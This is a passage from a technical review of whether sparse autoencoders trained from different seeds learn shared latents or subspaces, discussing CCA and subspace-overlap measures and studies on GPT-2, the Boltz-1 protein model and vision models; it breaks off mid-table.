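The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind language models, where every measure did better than guessing and CCA was among the best. CKA also has a disadvantage for sparse autoencoders, because unmatched latents tend to fire rarely and contribute little variance, so two runs could have a high CKA even if their unmatched latents had nothing in common.

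### Earlier work on neurons

Years before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models, researchers asked whether training runs share units or only subspaces. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost the same accuracy. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one network with those of every neuron in another. The share of neurons with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

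Li's team tested whether the neurons without a counterpart represented something new or something the other network represented along different axes. They predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with an L1 penalty to keep most weights at zero. An average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second was enough for a reasonably accurate prediction. The researchers concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but learn different basis vectors within them. Their evidence comes from the two layers in which neurons matched best one to one. In the fourth and fifth layers, where most neurons lacked a counterpart, predictions without a penalty were hardly better than predictions with a penalty strong enough to remove most of the weights. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations differed or the fitting had failed.

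Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) used a stricter definition in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They represented each neuron by its vector of activations over many inputs. Two groups of neurons, one from each network, match if every neuron in each group lies within a small tolerance of the span of the other group. Any union of matches is also a match, so there is a single largest one. They found it by starting with all neurons and repeatedly deleting those that the other network's remaining neurons could not linearly reproduce within the tolerance. In most convolutional layers of the deep networks they tested, almost no neurons remained. More remained in layers close to the input or output, but few small groups matched even there.

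These results are less contradictory than they seem. In Wang's procedure, each deletion shrinks the span available to the remaining neurons, so a few deletions can cause many more. CKA can be high even if only the main axes of variation agree. Kornblith and colleagues did find that the subspace common to two networks consisted mostly of high-variance directions and had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the last layer before the output, it had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. So whether two networks "share a subspace" depends heavily on whether the measure counts every neuron equally or weights directions by variance.

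### Why complete dictionaries always correlate

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations will almost inevitably have a high canonical correlation between all of run A's latents and all of run B's. Let xᵥ be the component of the activation along any direction v. Each run's reconstruction of xᵥ is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of its latents' activation values, in which latent i has weight dᵢ · v. CCA searches over all weighted sums, so the highest canonical correlation is at least as high as the correlation between the two reconstructions.

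Both reconstructions approximate the same quantity, which limits how much they can differ. Suppose that each explains 89% of the variance of xᵥ and is a least-squares fit, meaning that no other weighting of that run's latents would have a smaller squared error. The squared correlation between a least-squares fit and its target equals the explained variance, so each reconstruction has a correlation of √0.89 = 0.943 with xᵥ. Treated as vectors over tokens, each is at an angle of 19.4 degrees to xᵥ. The two reconstructions can therefore be at most 38.7 degrees apart, and their correlation is at least

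cos 38.7° = 2(0.89) − 1 = 0.78.

The bound holds even though trained autoencoders are not exact least-squares fits. For any reconstruction, the squared correlation with the target is at least as large as the explained variance, because errors of scale lower the explained variance but do not change the correlation.

If both runs explain at least 89% of the variance along every direction of a 768-dimensional activation space, at least 768 of the canonical correlations between their latent activations are 0.78 or higher. This bound depends only on how well the latents reconstruct the activations, so it holds whether the latents are identical, rotated, split or completely different. Even the raw activations, which involve no dictionary, would have canonical correlations of at least 0.943 with either run.

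The 89% has to hold along the direction in question, which a figure for the activations as a whole does not guarantee. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions with the same squared error and sparsity can preserve different information, with each allowing better linear predictions of some quantity than the other. Deshpande also trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small, adding to one member of each pair a training term that rewards preserving such predictions. This reduced the distortion of the predictions by 10.6–11.4% with practically no change in reconstruction error. Low canonical correlations between complete dictionaries could therefore reveal low-variance directions that only one run reconstructs well, although high correlations would still not show that the runs have similar latents.

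### Too many latents for the number of tokens

Using too few tokens can also make unrelated latents appear to agree. If a dictionary has n latents whose activations on n tokens are linearly independent, any list of n numbers can be written exactly as a weighted sum of those activations. Kornblith and colleagues prove that, for this reason, any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to all representations with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents compared on 30,000 tokens could therefore reach a perfect canonical correlation even if their latents were unrelated.

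Smaller groups don't remove the problem entirely. The chance level of r/d for subspace overlap also applies here, with the number of latents in place of r and the number of tokens in place of d. For two unrelated groups of 1,000 latents on 10,000 tokens, the mean squared canonical correlation is about 0.1. The largest canonical correlation is much higher, around 0.6 for normally distributed data, because CCA chooses the combinations of latents that maximize it.

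Comparing sparse latents takes more data than these figures suggest. At the average firing rate of the unstable latents in Gerasimov's runs, a latent would be active on about 18 of 10,000 tokens. If two latents each fire on one token in the sample, and by chance it is the same token, their correlation is 1.

### A test restricted to unmatched latents

A more informative test compares only the unmatched latents and measures their correlations on new text. The researcher first splits the data into a fitting set and a test set by document, since splitting by token would put neighbouring words from the same sentence into both. On the fitting set, the researcher uses linear regression to predict each unmatched latent's activations from the matched latents of both runs, then subtracts the prediction. Otherwise, two unmatched latents could correlate merely because both tend to fire alongside the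 same matched latent. The researcher then runs CCA on the residuals to find weights for combining the latents in each run, preferably with a ridge penalty to discourage extreme weights on rare latents. Finally, the researcher applies the same regression and CCA weights to the test set and measures the correlations there. Combinations that correlated by chance in the fitting set should lose most of their correlation in the test set.

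The result needs at least two controls. In the first, the researcher pairs run A's activation values with run B's values from different documents and repeats the procedure. This shows how much correlation remains when the runs have no tokens in common. But real latents will nearly always score higher than this control, because both groups respond to the same input activations. A stricter control replaces run B's unmatched latents with artificial ones that have random encoder rows and biases set so that they fire as often as the latents they replace. Only a score well above the artificial latents' score would indicate that the two runs had learned related firing patterns.

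A weaker form of the reconstruction bound also applies to unmatched latents. Matched latents leave part of each activation unexplained, and the unmatched latents in both runs help to reconstruct this remainder. If the unmatched latents in each run explain a fraction q of the remainder's variance along some direction, their canonical correlation must be at least 2q − 1. This bound is only 0.2 for q = 0.6 and guarantees nothing for q below 0.5, so a high score is much more informative for unmatched latents than for complete dictionaries.

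Paulo and Belrose did not run this kind of test when they compared seeds. Even a strong positive result would be somewhat ambiguous, because a rotation and a split can both produce canonical correlations near 1, and one has to look at the weights to tell them apart. A single latent on one side and a few on the other, all with positive weights, would suggest a split.

### SVCCA on decoder weights

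SVCCA can also compare sparse autoencoders from different language models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed that these autoencoders span similar spaces even if their individual latents differ. They paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then placed the decoder directions from each model in a matrix, with paired latents in matching rows, and applied SVCCA to the two matrices. Here the examples are pairs of latents instead of tokens, and the variables are the dimensions of each model's activation space. A high score means that a linear function of the decoder directions in one model predicts a linear function of their partners' directions in the other.

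For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B scored 0.84, with a random baseline of 0.008. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of the two Gemma 2 models in *Semantic Convergence* and obtained a maximum of 0.73, with random baselines between 0.005 and 0.034. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for one subject between Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M. They report 0.83 for 24 pairs of latents related to emotions (random baseline 0.15) and 0.59 for 228 pairs related to time (0.05). But Son and colleagues found a score of 0.03 for a combined group of countries and people, below its shuffled baseline of 0.13.

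With 24 pairs and at least 512 dimensions, CCA on the full matrices would give a perfect score for any pairing, so the baseline of 0.15 implies that the researchers kept very few axes. Across Lan's subject groups, the baselines are close to 0.8/√n for n pairs, which is the average absolute correlation between two unrelated variables with n observations. The baselines would follow this pattern if the score compared just one axis from each model. In that case, a score of 0.70 would mean that the paired decoder directions have a similar order along one leading axis, which is much weaker than agreement between whole subspaces.

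The random baselines also test the pairing of rows. Reordering the rows of a matrix reduced the score from 0.70 to 0.009 without changing the subspace that the decoder directions span, so the score does not measure subspace overlap.

The choice of latents is a larger difficulty when comparing two runs on one model. Lan's team discarded pairs whose most activating tokens shared no words, pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. In most comparisons, only 10–30% of pairs remained. This filtering is reasonable for finding structure that different models share, but it removes the latents without a good counterpart, which are the ones that differ between seeds.

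### When to fit an alignment

Comparisons between models have to allow for a linear map because the models' activation spaces have no common coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, demonstrated this with nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one copy usually reconstructed another copy's activations with more error than always predicting the average activation. After McCann fitted the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

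This is good evidence that separately trained models use different coordinates, but weaker evidence that they share features. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the original activations also reached 94–98%, so an autoencoder can reconstruct inputs well even when they don't contain the features it learned. McCann also reports an average nearest cosine of 0.91–0.93 between dictionaries from different copies. That is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which should leave even the nearest of many thousands of directions with a cosine of only about 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from identical weights.

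Two autoencoders trained on the same fixed model don't need to be aligned. Both reconstruct the same activation x, so their decoder directions can be compared directly. Fitting a rotation first would make the comparison uninformative, because for any two eight-dimensional subspaces, some rotation maps one exactly onto the other. Two groups of latents with perpendicular spans, and so zero overlap, would then appear to agree perfectly.

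## What direct tests of subspace agreement have found

Two studies from 2026 compare the spans of latents that do not recur across seeds, with nearly opposite results. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the least reproducible latents in each of many dictionaries for GPT-2 small and find that they occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run. Jedryszek and Crook start from individual latents in a protein model, compare the small groups of latents that fire with them, and find no more agreement than for uninterpretable latents.

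### The unstable latents of GPT-2

Gerasimov's team trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 64 latents active on each token. They used a billion tokens of web text for each run and fixed the sampling order, so the runs differ only in their initial weights. They estimated a reappearance probability for each latent, which is the fraction of other runs containing a latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a latent unstable if this probability is at most 5% and stable if it is at least 95%.

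By this definition, 9.8% of latents are unstable, or about 1,600 per dictionary, and 52% are stable. The remaining 38% reappear in some runs but not in others. The unstable share varies with the model, layer and dictionary size. It falls from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10, and stays below 5% in every layer tested in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, it rises from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grows from 16,384 to 65,536 latents.

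Longer training removes only some of the instability. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in the GPT-2 dictionaries fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement improves with training, but the plateau suggests that unfinished training is not the main reason for the remaining disagreement.

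Many unstable latents respond to spelling. Typical explanations of them, written by a language model, were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and surnames beginning with "Mc". Stable latents more often had explanations such as the phrase "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. Among explanations that predicted a latent's firing reasonably well, 39% of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. From the explanations alone, GPT-5 could tell unstable latents from stable ones with 88% accuracy on a test set of 50 of each. The runs therefore tend to disagree about the same kind of content, which is a first hint that their unstable latents have something in common.

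### How large the shared region is

The decoder directions of unstable latents are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable ones. For sets of equal size, Gerasimov and colleagues report an effective rank of 0.80–0.81 times the 768 dimensions for stable latents (about 620 dimensions), 0.65 times for latents at or below the 5% cutoff (about 500), and 0.59 times for those that reappear in at most 1% of runs (about 450). A set of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions also has an effective rank of about 0.8 times the maximum.

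The unstable latents take up 20–27% fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones. Gerasimov's team describe this as "reproducible low-dimensional structure", but the unstable latents still take up 450 to 500 dimensions, about three fifths of the space. In the synthetic model the team offer as an explanation, the unstable latents lie in a plane within a 32-dimensional space, which is only 6% of the dimensions. The full set of 1,600 unstable latents may take up more dimensions than measured, because it would usually have a higher effective rank than the size-matched samples.

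There is some evidence that the unstable latents are concentrated in the same place in each run, which doesn't follow from their being concentrated within each run. A linear classifier looks for a flat boundary in the activation space that separates unstable directions from all others, and a classifier fitted on one run also worked on another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents that it flags, was about 0.67 to 0.73. Flagging every latent would score about 0.18, since only a tenth of latents are unstable.

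This is good evidence that unstable directions lean the same way in different runs, but it isn't evidence about the subspaces they span. A subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it, so latents spread evenly over a subspace would have no overall lean for the classifier to detect. Conversely, 1,600 directions that all lean slightly towards a single direction could be easy to separate from the rest even if they had little else in common.

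The captured-share curves test the spans more directly. The team averaged the captured share over every pair of runs and plotted it next to its ceiling for each number of axes r, separately for unstable and stable latents. They conclude that the axes from one run approximate the corresponding latents in other runs accurately, even for unstable latents. The average covers all pairs of 96 runs, so luck with particular seeds can't explain the result.

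### What the curves leave open

The curves include a ceiling but no baselines for random subspaces, the principal components of the activations, or how well stable latents capture the unstable ones. Chance alone would give a captured share of r/768, or 59% at r = 450, so each curve is informative mainly where r is small or the captured share is well above r/768.

The captured share could be well above chance even if the two runs' unstable latents were unrelated. For example, each run might draw 1,600 directions independently from the same distribution, which puts 90% of the squared length evenly into 500 of the 768 dimensions and the rest evenly into the other 268. No latent in one run would correspond to any latent or group of latents in the other. But the first 500 axes from one run would still capture more than 80% of the other run's directions, because with so many draws both sets have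 nearly the same overall shape. The curves show that the unstable directions of different runs are distributed similarly, but not that they are different bases for a common set of concepts.

The shape of the activations could produce such a distribution. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper on when learned representations agree, proves that all optimal linear autoencoders for a given sample share one subspace, while the training procedure determines the axes within it. The paper predicts that in sparse autoencoders, similarly, the seed affects individual directions more than the subspaces that contain them. In the classic linear case, however, the shared subspace is the span of the leading principal components, so agreement on it follows from the variance of the data.

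Because unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that they may lie in low-variance directions, to which the squared error gives little weight. They tested this by training with a loss that counts errors in those directions more heavily. Instability went down, but the explained variance got substantially worse. If the ordinary loss leaves the same low-variance directions poorly determined in every run, unstable latents would gather there even if the runs had learned nothing in common about them. Comparing the captured share with that of the lowest-variance components, as well as the highest, would help to show whether they had. The control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 can't show this, because it covers only individual latents and not subspaces.

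*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a random baseline in its comparison, but for a different group of latents. In many language models, a few very large activation values put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. The paper groups the latents whose squared cosine with this direction is more than five times the median for their dictionary, then compares the span of this group in one reference run with its span in each of four other runs. The table gives the results for six of the nine models. In the last column, 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

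| Model | Dimensions of the space | Dimensions of the group | Overlap | Chance level | Overlap relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
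| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |

The GPT-2 group's dimension is almost equal to the effective rank of the most unstable latents in Gerasimov's dictionaries. Its overlap is 0.68, but the baseline for random subspaces of that size is 0.59, so even a high score can be mostly chance. Matched latents could account for the excess over that baseline, since the groups contain both matched and unmatched latents and 47% of latents in these GPT-2 dictionaries have a match in another run. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether unmatched latents share a subspace.

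The subspace analysis also leaves out the 38% of latents that are neither stable nor unstable. If these latents reappear in half of the other runs on average, about 19% of all latents in a comparison of two runs would be unmatched latents from this middle group, compared with just under 10% from the unstable group. The middle group would then make up roughly two thirds of the latents that a researcher with two dictionaries would call unmatched. Their spans may agree more than those of unstable latents, since their directions sometimes recur, but nobody has measured this.

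Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results are evidence for one mechanism that can cause instability, but do not prove that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. They also note that exactly which latents count as stable or unstable depends on the cosine threshold of 0.7 and the 5% cutoff, although the main trends hold under reasonable changes to both.

### How much the unstable latents matter

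The location of unstable latents matters little if they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Gerasimov's team tested their importance by setting randomly chosen latents to zero, then measuring the explained variance of the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than compensates for unstable latents firing less than half as often. They also repeated the test after rescaling each reconstruction to its original length, in case the damage came only from shorter vectors. The stable latents carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction, and removing the unstable ones had little effect.

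In another experiment, the researchers pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the pool. After about 2 million tokens of further training, a dictionary of the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probabilities explained essentially as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary of the least reproducible latents did worse than one trained from random weights on the same number of tokens. The latents in the first dictionary all began with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but some moved to directions that rarely recur during the further training. The researchers take this as a sign that such directions are useful for reconstruction and are not just training artefacts.

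*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* complicates the claim that unstable latents matter little. It ranks the latents in GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents by how much the next-token loss rises when each one is removed. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Each run reconstructs the dominant direction from a different set of latents, whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these latents disrupts the cancellation and raises the loss a lot.

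Only a few dozen latents in each GPT-2 dictionary behave like this. When the 2.3% of latents most aligned with the dominant direction are excluded, 77.5% of the 50 most important remaining latents have a match, compared with 47% for the whole dictionary. This fits the result from Gerasimov's team, whose averages over random samples could easily hide a few dozen unusual latents. Unstable latents are therefore unimportant on average, but a researcher who selects latents with the largest individual effects may get mostly unstable ones.

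### Individual latents in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook examine particular latents instead of a pooled set. They study Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its trunk repeatedly updates a representation of each residue (amino acid) in the chain and of each pair of residues. A second module then generates the positions of the atoms. The three dictionaries come from *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), an earlier study by the same two researchers and several colleagues. Each dictionary was trained from a different seed on layer 20 of the trunk and has 2,048 latents in 384 dimensions, with 256 latents active on each residue.

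The subspace test concerns five latents that seem to detect functional sites. Four fire on residues that hold a zinc ion in place. The fifth fires on the histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence of histidine, arginine and aspartate found in enzymes called kinases. Jedryszek and Crook checked these interpretations against databases of known sites. Among histidines and cysteines, the zinc latents fire at zinc sites 6 to 13 times as often as the frequency of those sites would predict. The HRD latent fires on the histidine in nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the data, a 114-fold enrichment over histidines in general (95% confidence interval 68 to 178).

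None of the five zinc latents recurs reliably across runs. When the researchers matched latents one to one, these five had average cosines of 0.21 to 0.41 with their partners in the other two runs. Allowing several latents to share a partner raised the range only to 0.24 to 0.42, so competition for partners explains little of the low similarity. The other runs could still represent the same sites along different axes of a shared subspace.

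To test subspace agreement, Jedryszek and Crook found the group of up to eight latents that fire with each target latent in each run, then compared the groups' spans between runs. They did the same for 20 latents that each detect one type of amino acid, and for latents that failed an interpretability test. In that test, a language model is given four examples on which a latent fires and one on which a different latent fires, and has to pick the odd one out.

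| Target latents | Method of finding groups | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Five zinc and HRD latents | Firing correlation | 0.13 |
| Latents that failed the interpretability test | Firing correlation | 0.23 (median 0.15) |
| 20 amino-acid latents | Firing correlation | 0.36 |
| 20 amino-acid latents | Decoder cosine | 0.85 |

The score for the zinc and HRD latents is above the chance level of 0.02 but no higher than the score for the uninterpretable latents. A single latent at 0.91 substantially raises the mean for the uninterpretable latents, so their median is the better comparison. For eight-dimensional groups, an overlap of 0.13 is equivalent to sharing about one dimension, and 0.36 to sharing about three.

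Jedryszek and Crook point out that the five latents should be compared with 0.36, not 0.85, because they have no good match in direction and any grouping of them has to rely on firing. Several simple residue detectors in the same dictionaries, such as those for glycine and tyrosine, scored 0.45, which suggests that the method can detect agreement for latents outside the control set.

Given the checks on rotated copies of a subspace, a fault in the overlap measure is unlikely to explain the low score. The measure also fell gradually, as it should, when Jedryszek and Crook added noise to a copy. But these checks use groups that share a subspace by construction, so they can't show whether firing correlations find the right groups.

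A search based on correlations probably sometimes misses relevant latents. The HRD latent fires strongly on fewer than 20 of the 196,175 residues, so its correlations with other latents depend on a handful of examples. Jedryszek and Crook found no relation between overlap and firing frequency across their sample of latents, which makes rarity a less likely explanation, although it is hard to rule out for a latent this rare. The search can also miss latents other than the narrow ones from a split. Bhalla and colleagues note that latents which jointly represent a curved concept may fire one after another as the input moves along the curve, so their activations need not correlate above the cutoff.

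The dictionaries show signs of splitting. Among 98 latents that fire mainly on one type of amino acid, the reproducible ones tend to cover a larger share of that amino acid's occurrences. Eighteen amino acids have more than one such latent, and for each of them the latent with the widest coverage is stable (an average cosine of at least 0.5). Only 29 of the other 78 latents for those amino acids are stable. This pattern would be expected if every run learned a broad latent for cysteine, for example, but divided cysteine's special contexts differently.

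### What an overlap of 0.13 can hide

Averaging over the principal angles creates a further difficulty, because the test can give a low score even when the other run represents the target latent perfectly. Suppose that the zinc latent's direction lies exactly within the span of the other run's group, but that the other seven dimensions of the two groups are unrelated. One principal angle is then zero, and the other seven contribute only what chance would give. The expected overlap is

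(1 + 7 × 7/383) / 8 ≈ 0.14,

which is about the same as the observed 0.13. The same average could also come from eight angles of about 69 degrees each, in which case the runs would share no direction at all.

The result is therefore strong evidence that the groups found by firing correlation are not rotations of each other, since rotations would give an overlap near 1. It is much weaker evidence against a zinc latent being a combination of a few latents in the other run. Testing that would require measuring how much of the zinc latent's own direction lies in the other group's span, or at least reporting the smallest angle. The similar median for uninterpretable latents doesn't help, because it is also unknown whether their directions lie in the other run's span.

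The average also comes from only five latents, all from one layer of one model, so a few more could change it considerably. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge this limit and that they used only one way of forming groups.

### Why the two results are compatible

Two runs can agree perfectly on a 500-dimensional region and still disagree on the groups of eight latents within it. If the unstable latents of two GPT-2 runs spanned exactly the same 500 dimensions, two unrelated eight-dimensional groups inside that region would have an expected overlap of 8/500, or 0.016, compared with 8/768, or 0.010, in the full 768-dimensional space. The pooled test could give a perfect score while the test on small groups stayed close to chance. Conversely, the low scores in Boltz-1 don't rule out a broad region that contains the unstable latents of all three runs.

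The studies also differ in what counts as a latent that fails to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues can identify latents that appear in at most 5% of other runs because they have 95 other runs to check, while Jedryszek and Crook have only two. If runs are independent, a latent that reappears in half of all runs has a one-in-four chance of being absent from both, so some of the five protein latents might belong to the middle group in a larger experiment.

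Differences in sparsity may also matter. The GPT-2 autoencoders activate 0.4% of their latents on each token, whereas the Boltz-1 autoencoders activate 12.5% on each residue. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data with known concept subspaces and found that the number of active latents affected whether a compact group of latents spanned each subspace. With too few active latents, unrelated groups each spanned part of it. Neither study of real models varies the number of active latents to see how subspace agreement changes, so some of the difference between their results could come from sparsity rather than from the difference between language and proteins.

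The studies also use different baselines. Gerasimov's team compare one run's axes with the best possible axes for the other run, which shows how much agreement is missing, though it is hard to tell how much would arise anyway. Jedryszek and Crook compare their score with chance, uninterpretable latents and latents known to recur. The comparison with uninterpretable latents is the more demanding one. The GPT-2 study has no similar comparison, so the agreement it found may be less specific than it looks.

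The two studies lead to different advice about unstable latents, more because of what the latents do than because of their geometry. In the ICML version of their abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across seeds as a practical filter for interpretability work. In Boltz-1, however, keeping only latents with an average cosine of at least 0.5 discards all four zinc latents and the HRD latent. This filter keeps six of the seven interpretable latents that respond to an amino acid broadly, but only three of the ten that respond to one in specific contexts. The unstable latents tend to be narrow in both models. Losing a latent for words starting with "Tor" may matter little, but the zinc latents correspond to sites that biologists care about.

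Jedryszek and Crook didn't intervene on the zinc latents, so their work doesn't show whether Boltz-1 uses them. The GPT-2 study measured effects on the model's output, but only for large random samples of latents. It didn't test whether unstable latents from different runs have the same effects.

Some of the most useful measurements would not require training new dictionaries. One could form small groups around individual unstable latents in the 96 GPT-2 runs, or pool the unstable latents of the three Boltz-1 runs and compare the subspace they span with the principal components of the activations. Even then, overlap between decoder spans would not show when the latents are active or how strongly, so two groups could span the same subspace and still add different vectors to the reconstruction of a given token.

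## Testing whether one dictionary can rebuild the other's unmatched latents

Two runs can share a subspace even if some unmatched latents in one run are not recombinations of latents in the other. To rebuild a latent, the other run must have latents that together add the same vector on the same tokens.

### Four levels of recombination

The weakest claim is that the latent's direction is a weighted sum of the other run's directions. This is true of almost any direction, including a random one, since a full dictionary usually spans the whole space. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents doesn't make the claim much stronger, because it has about 500 effective dimensions, and writing one direction in terms of the others could take hundreds of them.

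Rebuilding an unmatched latent from the other dictionary is more informative if it takes only a few directions with positive weights. The weights have to be positive because a latent can add its direction but not subtract it. A fit with these limits can fail, but it should still be compared with fits from random dictionaries.

A stronger claim is that those few latents also reproduce the missing latent's contribution, which requires them to fire on the tokens where it fires, in the right proportions, and add nothing elsewhere. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity of direction and similarity of firing can vary independently.

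The last level is the downstream effect, the change in the model's output when the latent is removed. Latents with identical contributions have identical effects, because removing either one gives the later layers the same input, but the effects can differ when the contributions are only nearly identical. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example of two latents that share a large component u and differ in a small component, which is v in one and −v in the other. If u has no effect on the later layers, removing one latent has the opposite effect of removing the other, even though their decoder cosine is 0.98 when v is a tenth as long as u.

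### Fitting directions and losing them at the cutoff

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much agreement is lost in going from directions to active latents. Li trained TopK autoencoders from six seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia 70M, with 16,384 latents each and 32 active per token. For every ordered pair of runs, Li approximated each decoder direction and encoder row of one run with a sparse, positively weighted combination of those in the other. A single direction was enough for only 20% of decoder directions, and the rest needed several or could not be fitted closely enough.

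Li then used these fits to translate attribution graphs between runs. An attribution graph is a table that estimates how much each latent at one layer affects the encoder score (the number that TopK ranks) of each latent at the next. Exact fits would convert one run's table into the other's exactly. Li's fits reproduced 57% of the table's squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. They also did better than random combinations of the same sparsity for every pair of runs.

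For latents active in the first run, the fits reproduced 85% of the table when they could use all of the second run's latents. The figure dropped to 47% when Li allowed only latents active on the same token. Most of the loss came from excluding latents that had just missed the TopK cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. The second run therefore often has suitable directions that are inactive on the token in question. These figures combine matched and unmatched latents, so they don't show how well the fits work for unmatched latents alone.

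### Removing a latent and its match

The most direct test of contributions and effects comes from image models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li removed a latent from one run, removed its match from another, and compared the changes in the model's output. Li used DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP, trained on images paired with text. For each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five autoencoders with different seeds.

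From each autoencoder, Li sampled 128 latents and found their one-to-one matches in the other four runs by decoder cosine, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Removing a latent means subtracting its contribution from every token (here an image patch or a summary of the whole image) and running the remaining layers. If δ is the resulting change in the output and δ′ is the change from removing the match, the output error is

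Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 images that Li did not use for training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. A match with the right effect at half strength just passes.

The pass rate was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. Raising the bound from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the lowest rate only to 16% and the highest only to 75%.

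Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When the second autoencoder had random decoder directions and learned only its encoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When the second autoencoder was trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed across the two settings Li tested. When Li kept the trained autoencoders but shuffled the matches among the sampled latents, none of the 4,608 resulting pairs passed. So the passes reflect specific correspondences between latents and can't be due to a loose criterion.

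Exceeding the usual threshold of 0.7 was necessary for a pair to pass, but not sufficient. Li calls a match weak if its decoder cosine or its encoder cosine is 0.7 or lower, which is slightly broader than the definition of an unmatched latent used so far. No weak match passed. Among the other pairs, 59% passed in the first setting, 79% in the second and 89% in the third. So in the first setting, DINOv2's layer 6, about four in ten pairs that most studies would count as the same latent had clearly different effects.

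### Predicting the effect from the contributions

Running the later layers for every latent is slow, so Li also compared the contributions directly. Suppose that the two latents have activation values z and z′ and directions d and d′ of length one. Expanding the square gives

Σ‖z′d′ − zd‖² = Σz² + Σz′² − 2(d · d′)Σzz′.

Dividing by Σz² gives the layer error,

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activation values over all tokens, and r is the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. The error is zero only if the latents have the same direction, fire on the same tokens and fire equally strongly.

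Two latents that look very similar by both measures can still fail a bound of 0.25. With c = 0.9, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38. For given cosines, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)², so it can fall below 0.25 only if cρ is above about 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if the two latents always fire together. This arithmetic mostly explains why no weak match passed, and that result doesn't show whether several latents together could do better.

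The layer error predicted the output test's result well. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, whereas a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. One exception, with a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45, persisted on three separate sets of images. Suvorikova's team constructed a case in which later layers amplify a small difference. Such cases seem possible but rare in these models.

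### Replacing a latent with several latents

A one-to-one match can't capture a latent that splits into several in the second run, so Li also tried two ways of building a replacement from multiple latents in that run. Greedy selection picks up to eight latents, one at a time and at full strength, each time choosing the one that brings their summed contributions closest to the target latent's contribution. Ridge regression assigns a weight to every latent in the second dictionary, with a small penalty on large weights. Li fitted both on one set of 500 images and tested them on another by removing the whole replacement and measuring the output error.

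| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half size |
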